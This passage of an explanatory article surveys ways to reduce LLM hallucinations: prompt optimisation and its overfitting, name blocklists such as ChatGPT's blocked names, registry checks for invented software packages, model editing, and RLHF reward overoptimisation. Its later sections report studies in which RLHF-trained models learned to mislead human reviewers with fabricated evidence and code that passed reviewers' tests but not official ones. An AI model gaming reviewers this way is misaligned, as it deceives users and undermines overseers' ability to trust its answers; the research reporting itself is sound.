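An audit can supply the comments in step 3. A reviewer's note that "the court exists, but it has never issued a decision under this name" gives the optimiser more information than a mark of zero. Agrawal and colleagues point out that GEPA can use such notes, but their benchmarks used programmed feedback.

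GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. It raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9, using an average of about 3,900 trial runs. Reinforcement learning raised the Qwen3 8B score to 48.9 using 24,000 runs, although it did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. These results make prompt revision look like a good first choice when feedback is scarce. However, the benchmarks covered mathematics, privacy, following instructions, and finding and combining evidence, and none measured hallucinations.

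### What an edit fixes and what it breaks

A new prompt that gets two more answers right than the old one may have fixed two and broken none, or fixed ten and broken eight. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, built an optimiser that records both numbers. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts, and two smaller models answered the questions. The table shows six of their nine combinations of benchmark and model. The optimiser used the validation questions for feedback and usually also for choosing a prompt, but it never saw the test questions.

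| Benchmark and model | Test questions | Fixed | Broken | Change on validation (points) | Change on test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay rulings, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +20.0 | +2.0 |
| Hearsay rulings, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | +12.0 | −2.0 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +14.3 | +23.8 |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +23.3 | +26.3 |
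| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | +6.2 | −3.3 |
| Exam questions in six subjects, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +5.5 | +2.0 |

Across all nine combinations, the new prompts fixed 101 test answers and broke 59. Random variation between runs would have changed some answers anyway, but it seems to account for a small part of the total. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 instruction-following questions, one result changed, compared with ten under an edited prompt for the same model.

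The hearsay test shows how a plausible edit can do this. The optimiser replaced the starting prompt's instruction "Decide whether the given statement is hearsay" with a six-step procedure that includes checking whether the statement would still be relevant if it were false. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on the 25 validation questions rose from 76% to 96%, but on the 49 test questions the new prompt produced only one more correct answer.

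Across runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. The gap was larger in a separate experiment with an earlier version of the optimiser, where the starting prompt scored 44 out of 64 on hearsay test questions. The optimiser's new prompt scored 47 (73.4%) when it was written without access to those questions, and 61 (95.3%) when the optimiser received them as feedback. A developer who writes a prompt from the regression set and then tests it on the same cases could therefore see a gain that mostly disappears on a fresh sample.

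An obvious remedy is to tell the optimiser which answers its last edit broke. Mitra and Mahmud tried this on the hearsay task, with five runs per condition. With this information, the number of training answers that changed per round fell from 5.2 to 3.1, but test accuracy still dropped by more than 5 points, as it did without the information.

### Rules that fit single cases

Prompts can also get worse because developers or optimisers keep adding exceptions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this prompt distributional overfitting. Let L_train(p) be the error of prompt p on the training examples and L_new(p) its error on a related but different set of tasks. The gap is

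Δ(p) = L_new(p) − L_train(p)

Under one definition, a prompt revision overfits when it lowers training error (L_train) but widens the gap (Δ) between training error and error on new tasks (L_new). This is a little too broad, because it includes revisions that improve the prompt on both sets of tasks. If training error falls from 30% to 10% and error on new tasks falls from 40% to 30%, the gap doubles. A developer should worry more when L_new rises.

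Fu and colleagues trace the problem to prompts that are both long and narrow. In a counting task, an instruction to list every item before counting applies to all inputs, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables applies to very few. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

I(p) = number of tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

where a rule's scope is its average relevance to the inputs, from 0 to 1. A 400-token prompt whose rules have an average scope of 0.25 scores 300, and a 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 scores 10. TextReg doesn't calculate this number, because nobody can measure scope directly. It uses a language model to control length and narrowness in three stages:

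1. Sort each proposed correction into general rules, patches for single cases, and matters of style. Keep only the general rules. A running list of earlier corrections helps, since a problem that keeps coming back is more likely to need a general rule.
2. Compare the latest prompt with the one before it. Look for growth in length beyond a set limit, and for rules that have become narrower.
3. Give the rewriting model the correction along with any advice to shorten or generalise. The correction takes priority, so a necessary exception can stay.

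The researchers optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and on school arithmetic, then tested them on puzzles with five or seven objects and on other arithmetic sets. The table shows average accuracy over the six new tasks, calculated from their results. TextGrad and REVOLVE are other automatic optimisers, and the fixed prompt asks the model to reason step by step.

| Model tested | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
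|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.9% | 59.1% | 61.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.7% | 57.5% | 61.1% | 64.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 78.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 80.4% |

TextGrad did worse than the fixed prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task, so optimising a prompt can easily make it worse. TextReg beat the fixed prompt by 4.6 points on average. Its headline gain of up to 11.8 points is over TextGrad. That gain came on five-object logic puzzles with Phi-3.5-Mini, where TextReg beat the fixed prompt by only 0.9 points.

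Overfitting to the training tasks may not explain all of TextGrad's losses. The optimisers tried out their prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't one of the four models in the table, so the test changed the model as well as the task. A prompt that works on one model could fail on another even if its rules aren't narrow.

### Better scores for the wrong reason

A rising score doesn't show that the feedback behind an edit was correct. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet optimise prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones. Accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks, although it should have dropped a lot if the optimiser learned from each correction. Their tests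 could reliably detect only large effects, so the wrong answers may still have done some harm.

Their explanation is that most edits concern general habits, such as working step by step or keeping answers short, which a model can suggest without learning anything from a particular question. This fits their finding that ten passes through the same 30 training questions produced no sign of overfitting. It doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues, who looked for damage on different tasks and with different models.

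One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles improved because of a critic's mistake. The puzzles ask which characters are telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer for a character is "unknown". A second model, acting as critic, wrongly labelled all three characters in one puzzle as truthful, when the status of one was impossible to determine. The optimiser then added a strongly worded rule against accepting "unknown", on the premise that every puzzle had a definite answer. Accuracy rose because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. With correct feedback, the optimiser usually wrote milder advice to try several approaches before answering "unknown". The model followed this advice less consistently, and accuracy was lower.

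A rule like this would be dangerous in a hallucination audit. If most questions put to the legal assistant have a relevant decision, telling the model that "a relevant decision always exists" could raise the number of correct answers. But it would also push the model to invent a decision when there is none, so the test needs enough questions on which the assistant should abstain.

Melcer and colleagues also examined why keeping the best-scoring prompt helps. On the logic puzzles, choosing among five candidate prompts gave better results than accepting every edit, but checking a single candidate before accepting it made no significant difference. The benefit seems to have come mainly from having more attempts, although more attempts also make it more likely that a prompt scores best by luck on a small validation set.

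### When a few examples are enough

There are also good reasons to expect some prompts to work beyond the cases that produced them. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, start from a standard result in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ error on the sample + √((K + log(m/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of labelled examples, and K is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt. A long prompt full of odd exceptions is less probable than a short, natural one, so it has a larger K and a weaker guarantee. The language model must assign these probabilities without having seen the examples used to measure the error.

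Madras and colleagues tested this on hate speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they searched for the prompt with the best guarantee, they got "Is this hate speech?", with a K of 17.4. When they searched for accuracy alone, they got a much longer question that listed race, religion and other characteristics, with a K of 83.3. With 160 examples and δ = 0.1, the square root is 0.28 for the short prompt and 0.53 for the long one. The long prompt made fewer errors on the training examples (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on the test examples (14.1% against 11.2%).

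Using a related formula, the researchers could guarantee only that the short prompt's error was below 46.8%, while a coin toss would give 50%. The guarantee is therefore much too loose to certify a product. It also covers only new examples from the same source, so it does not apply to the shifted tasks that Fu and colleagues used. In practice, it gives a reason to prefer the simpler of two prompts when their scores are close.

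Another approach is to look for patterns before writing any rule. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* for models that answer questions about images. A stronger model first describes each image on which the answer was wrong, without seeing the wrong answer or the right one, so that it doesn't invent an explanation to fit a known result. It then receives up to 30 descriptions with their errors and summarises the mistakes that recur. For charts, the resulting prompt included an instruction to read the axes, units and legend before comparing values.

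With 150 training examples per task, these prompts scored an average of 2.4 points higher than those from the best competing method. Grouping the errors can't explain all of the advantage, because the competing optimisers weren't given the images. The prompts also worked well on models they weren't written for. On Qwen3.5-4B, prompts written for three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a TextGrad prompt written for Qwen3.5-4B itself. Similarly, GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points without changes.

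### How many rules a prompt can hold

Each added rule, even a general one, makes the model less likely to follow all of them. If a model follows each rule 98% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will follow all of ten rules in 82% of answers and all of fifty in 36%. Rules can also interfere with one another. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested a limit on line length in computer code. Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed it 99% of the time when it was the only style rule, and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time. With five other rules in the prompt, the figures fell to 20% and 2%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably handle six rules much better.

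The limit also depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models from 2025 or earlier between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. A developer may therefore add rules for months without visible harm before the next few make the model follow the old ones less reliably. Rules from a hallucination audit could cause this decline sooner, because deciding whether a source supports a claim is harder than including a keyword.

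A few irrelevant sentences in a prompt can sometimes sharply lower a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics. They found a prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers by copying the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. Nobody reading that prompt would have predicted the failure. Ordinary clutter should do far less harm, since this prompt came from a deliberate search for damage.

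Developers can look for rules to delete by removing them one at a time. When Melcer and colleagues did this with the eight sections of their logic-puzzle prompt, the section that banned "unknown" stood out as the one that affected accuracy. A rule against a rare hallucination may look useless in such a test because the error doesn't come up. Before deleting the rule, developers should run the prompt without it several times on each flagged case that led to it, and check whether the error returns.

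## Blocklists, filters and single-fact corrections

A new line in the prompt affects every request, but developers can also target a single known error. These targeted fixes differ in where the correction is kept and what triggers it.

| Fix | What the developer stores | When it fires | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| String filter | Forbidden names or phrases | The prompt or answer contains a match | A program withholds the answer or has the model try again |
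| Register check | A list of real items, such as court decisions | The answer names an item that isn't on the list | A program removes the item, warns the user or has the model try again |
| Retrieval of past failures | Flagged cases and their corrections | A new request resembles a stored one | A program adds the correction to the prompt before the model answers |
| Model edit | Altered weights | On every request, though ideally it matters only for the edited fact | The model gives the new fact unaided |

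### What false alarms cost

Suppose a known error occurs in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and a filter catches 90% of those answers but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 contain the error and the filter stops 90 of them. It also stops 999 of the 99,900 good answers, or about 11 for each error caught. In general, the number of good answers lost per error caught is

f(1 − p)/(s · p)

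where p is the share of answers with the error, s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of good answers that it blocks.

This ratio gets worse as the model improves. If retraining cuts the error to 1 in 10,000 answers, an unchanged filter blocks 111 good answers for each error. At the original error rate, f would have to be about 0.09% for the filter to block only one good answer per error. An exact match on "Dellarosa v. Northline Air" should have a much lower f than that, because hardly any good answer contains those words. But a filter on a real person's name also blocks every true statement that names that person.

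The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after a match. The user may be delayed by only a few seconds if the model tries again, but gets no answer if the program ends the conversation.

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how ChatGPT stopped partway through an answer, erased the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same error when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so the filter must have been checking the output as well.

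The error also appeared for Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT had made serious false claims about at least two of them. According to Fortune (2023), it had listed Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers say he had reported the bribes. Turley, an American law professor, writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) that ChatGPT accused him of sexual harassment on a student trip to Alaska that never took place, and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist.

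Turley believes false stories explain the other blocks too. That is less clear for Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who had criticised AI agents in print. He said he hadn't asked OpenAI to exclude him and didn't know why it had happened, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*. Scorza is an Italian lawyer who tests data-protection rules by using himself as an example.

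OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name, but it never explained the other blocked names. In a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, Ars Technica journalist Benj Edwards said the blocks came from a hard-coded filter that dated from April 2023, after a defamation settlement with Hood. Techdirt's writer regarded this as speculation.

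Blocking a name as a text string affects everyone who shares that name. One David Mayer was a theatre historian in Manchester who spent his last years struggling with travel and banking restrictions because a Chechen rebel had used his name as an alias. Another is David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who denied asking for the block. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that when an unrelated user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, ChatGPT refused to acknowledge it.

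OpenAI had fixed "David Mayer" by 3 December, but *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) found that the other five names still caused the error. When MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked about Turley the following April, ChatGPT still refused. The filter probably stopped ChatGPT from repeating the harassment story. But Turley notes that the block applied only to ChatGPT's own sites, and Microsoft's Bing, which used GPT-4, had repeated the story in 2023.

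### Legal demands to remove a falsehood

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The reply also included real details of his life. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires personal data to be accurate.

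The privacy group noyb had already complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking stops the false date from appearing but doesn't supply the correct one. In Holmen's case, noyb asked the data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model, as Dawn reports. ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the murder story, which noyb attributed to its new ability to search the web. A search can supply better evidence without removing the false association from the model's weights, so the story could return when search is off.

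On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat specific false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary. Vetrugno (2026) recounts in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly described the publisher as running subscription scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held the company directly liable. Google plans to appeal, and Security Management quotes it as saying that the decision isn't final.

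The injunction covers the false claims, so Google can still mention the companies. But a filter on the exact wording would be a weak safeguard, because the model writes new summaries and could make the same accusation in other words. The false claims appeared for searches that included words such as "scam", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Google could therefore turn off the summary for searches that combine either company's name with such a word, which would keep most true statements about them.

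### Lists of bad names and lists of good ones

Software packages show how much a list can catch. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register it, upload malicious code and wait for someone to install it on the model's advice.

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

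A blocklist can stop an invented name only when it recurs. Researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A blocklist entry would therefore have stopped the name in between 45% and 59% of all reruns.

Different prompts are a harder test for a blocklist. Across the whole study, the models invented 205,474 different package names, so a list that added each name after its first appearance could have blocked at most 53% of the inventions. Even that figure overstates how well the list would work on new tasks, because the researchers asked for the packages behind each piece of code in more than one way, and some repeats came from the same task. Most of the names (81%) were each invented by only one model, so a list made for one model would miss most of the names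 that another invents.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, a similar rate to the commercial models of 2024. All five invented the same 104 names, which account for 42% of the 6,363 invented mentions (calculated from the study's counts). Blocking just those names could therefore stop a large share of invented mentions, although it would catch somewhat less on new questions because the names were picked from the same answers used to calculate the 42%. The other 2,178 names appeared fewer than twice each on average. Also blocking names similar to those on the list wouldn't help much, since 54 of the 104 are one edit away from a real package, and the filter would block those real packages too.

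Checking names against a registry of real packages can stop an invented name the first time it appears. Spracklen and colleagues consider this check ineffective as a defence, because an attacker can register the invented name, which adds it to the list. This seems uncommon in Churilov's data, where 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. A check against the live registries would still have stopped about 99% of the names. That is a good result for preventing broken code but less reassuring for security, because an attacker needs only one popular name.

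Some wrong names are already in the registry. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged belonged to existing low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These names pass an existence check, so Raj and Sahu added a classifier that looks at the name and the package's registry data. Churilov counts a package as real if it existed when the model named it, so Churilov's figures leave out such lookalikes.

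Registers also cause false alarms when they are out of date or use different names from the answers. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used package lists from 2025 and treated the names in import statements as package names. Programmers install PyYAML, for example, but import it as "yaml". For Claude Haiku 4.5, 240 of the 1,394 supposed inventions (17%) turned out to be real packages.

A program can also check names while the model is still writing. *PackMonitor* (2026) does this for package names to try to eliminate invented ones. This would avoid discarding a whole answer, but a real package can still be the wrong one for the job.

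### Putting corrections into the prompt

Retrieval can cover errors that come back in different words. A program turns each flagged case and each new request into a vector that represents its meaning. If a request's vector is close enough to a flagged case's, the program adds the stored correction for that case to the prompt. A request for "the Northline baggage case" could then bring up the warning about Dellarosa even though the strings don't match. The developer has to choose a threshold for closeness, which will add irrelevant warnings if it is too loose and miss paraphrases if it is too strict.

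Spracklen and colleagues tested a related method that retrieves statements about what real packages can do instead of past failures. They stored 65,000 of these statements and added the five most relevant to each prompt. They compared this with asking the model whether its packages were real and, if it answered no, having it try again up to five times. They also fine-tuned the models on answers with the invented names removed. The table shows the share of packages that were still invented.

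| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Asking the model to check and try again | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Retrieving real packages | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |

Self-checking did little for CodeLlama because the model classified most names as real. Fine-tuning removed the most invented names, but it cut the share of problems DeepSeek solved in a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids that kind of damage.

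### Editing one fact in the weights

Model editing tries to replace a single fact without retraining. A well-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one layer of the network as a memory in which a matrix W turns a vector k for a subject into a vector Wk for what the model recalls about it. To correct a fact about subject k\*, ROME first finds a vector v\* that makes the model give the right answer. It then changes the matrix to

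W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C records how the subject vectors in ordinary text vary together. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other subject k, the output moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

so a subject with little overlap hardly changes, while one with a similar vector picks up part of the edit. This resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found when they taught models about made-up cities with realistic names. The formula also does nothing to work out what follows from the new fact. After an edit that corrects which court decided a case, the model may still name a judge from the wrong court.

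Many early tests of editing didn't check whether the model had been wrong before the edit. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with HalluEditBench, a set of more than 6,000 hallucinations that models had actually produced. The researchers tested seven editing methods on three open models. On the edited fact, the methods that changed the weights did worse than two that left the weights unchanged, one of which put the correction in the prompt. On paraphrased questions, every method except the prompt correction brought only a slight gain or made the answers worse. On questions that required reasoning from the corrected fact, gains were marginal at best. With the prompt correction, models also tended to abandon the corrected answer when later messages challenged it.

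*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that earlier tests of model editing had often given the model the correct preceding words as it predicted each next word of the answer, so an early mistake couldn't spoil the rest. When the models had to write the whole answer themselves, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. The editing methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. These experiments used small models and the editing methods of the time, so newer ones may do better. But a large audit can produce more than 1,000 flagged cases, and a developer who wants to correct each one separately would be safer keeping the corrections outside the weights, where a mistaken entry is also easy to delete.

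## How training learns what reviewers reward instead of what is true

A consistent mistake in reviewers' judgements can affect everything a model writes, while a wrong blocklist entry affects only the answers that match it. The reviewers' mistake has this wider effect because RLHF turns a slight preference between two kinds of answer into a large difference in how often the model gives them.

### How a small preference grows

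Since the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, two answers a and b to the same prompt end up with the odds

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

In the Bradley–Terry model, e^(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that a reviewer prefers answer a to answer b. Training therefore multiplies the model's starting odds of giving a rather than b by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.2 the power is 5, so if reviewers prefer a to b 55% of the time, which is preference odds of 1.22, training multiplies the model's odds by 2.7.

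Suppose a legal assistant gives three kinds of answer to hard questions. A hedged answer correctly names a related decision and warns that it may not apply. A subtle fabrication cites an invented decision in the proper form, and a blatant one cites a court that doesn't exist. The starting model gives these answers 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2 and −1. At β = 0.2 the multipliers are about 148, 403 and 0.007. After rescaling, the model gives the hedged answer 33% of the time, the subtle fabrication 67% and the blatant one almost never. If reviewers notice only the blatant fabrications, the error rate they observe falls from 30% to nearly zero, while the actual error rate rises from 60% to 67%.

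The result depends on how hard the developer trains:

| β | Hedged and correct | Subtle fabrication | Blatant fabrication | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 48% | 39% | 13% | 52% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 52% | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 85% |

Light training mostly removes blatant fabrications, so the total number of fabrications falls. Once few blatant ones are left, further training mostly replaces correct answers with subtle fabrications.

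This can happen even if reviewers don't like fabrications. If 30% of reviewers looked up the decision and chose the hedged answer, while the rest judged by appearance and chose the fabrication 79% of the time, the fabrication would be chosen 55% of the time overall. That would produce the gap of 0.2 between the top two rewards.

### Training past the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a similar rise and fall in their experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could buy from people, so they used a large reward model as a "gold standard" instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked its answers with the gold one.

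They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the small reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning score at d = e^(a/b − 1). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks when the program picks the best of about 150 answers. With about 22,000 answers, a quarter of that gain is gone, although the small reward model's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the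 best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A few hundred flagged cases from an audit would be far too few to train a reward model like these from scratch. Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

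Whenever a developer selects answers by a noisy score, some of the apparent improvement is inevitably noise. If the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. But this kind of noise can't explain the peak, because a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must contribute to the fall. In the legal example, the other cause is a systematic error that gives a false answer the highest score.

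The gold model stands in for the reviewers, so these curves show how far training can depart from reviewers' own judgement. If the gold model and the reviewers miss the same errors, the gold score could keep rising while the answers become less true. Measuring this effect requires real people and questions with known answers.

### An experiment with real reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (A different team developed RLFH, in which a model grades its own statements.) Wen and Zhong's team trained small models with RLHF and had people judge answers to 250 questions per task, written before and after training. The judges didn't know which model had written an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

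In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. The researchers trained the model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models.

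In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. A pilot study had found that people write only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program in training if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

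| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers became harder to catch after training. With the first reward, the readers did worse than random guessing.

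Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the training, so the decline wasn't confined to a few gullible people.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and it could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model defended one answer throughout and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated statistics, which the reviewer cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the student reviewers relied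 on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's failed program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem in the code for the reading task. During reinforcement learning, the code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98%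 of the time, whatever the question.

If a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on finding it, training can only teach it to argue better. Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

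Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long document either. They also point out that widely used training software cuts long texts short.

That defence is partly convincing. People who rate a chatbot's answers often have no source to check, and a reward model trained on their ratings cannot look one up. But a developer would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though much better evidence about training when nobody can check the facts.

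The rerun doesn't settle the question either. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, had become more convincing. They also did little work on the programming experiment. About 30% of its problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in that experiment.

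### Confident wording and tired reviewers

Reviewers who can't check a claim have to judge the answer by its other qualities. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Assertiveness matters most for hallucination, because an honest answer to a hard question usually expresses some doubt. If reviewers mark answers down for doubt, the hedged answer in the legal example loses reward even though it is the only correct one.

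*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress changes what reviewers prefer. Some reviewers may also label violent or abusive material for the same employer, and the strain of that work could carry over to their reviews. A reviewer who might value a careful answer when calm might prefer a warm or reassuring one under strain.

They argue that the reward model learns from the mean preference across all the states reviewers were in when they judged. If mood varies at random around a neutral point, its effects cancel as the data grow, but the effects of a persistent shift don't. Suppose reviewers are equally likely to choose the hedged answer or the subtle fabrication when rested, but choose the fabrication 75% of the time when exhausted. If they make a fifth of their judgements while exhausted, they will choose the fabrication in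 55% of comparisons overall, and collecting ten times as many judgements won't change that. High agreement between reviewers wouldn't rule out such a shift, because reviewers who work under the same conditions may shift together.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but report no measured effect. Public preference data rarely include reviewers' hours worked or previous tasks. A developer who runs an audit could easily record both and give reviewers the same answers to rate at the start and end of a shift.

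### Agreeing with the user

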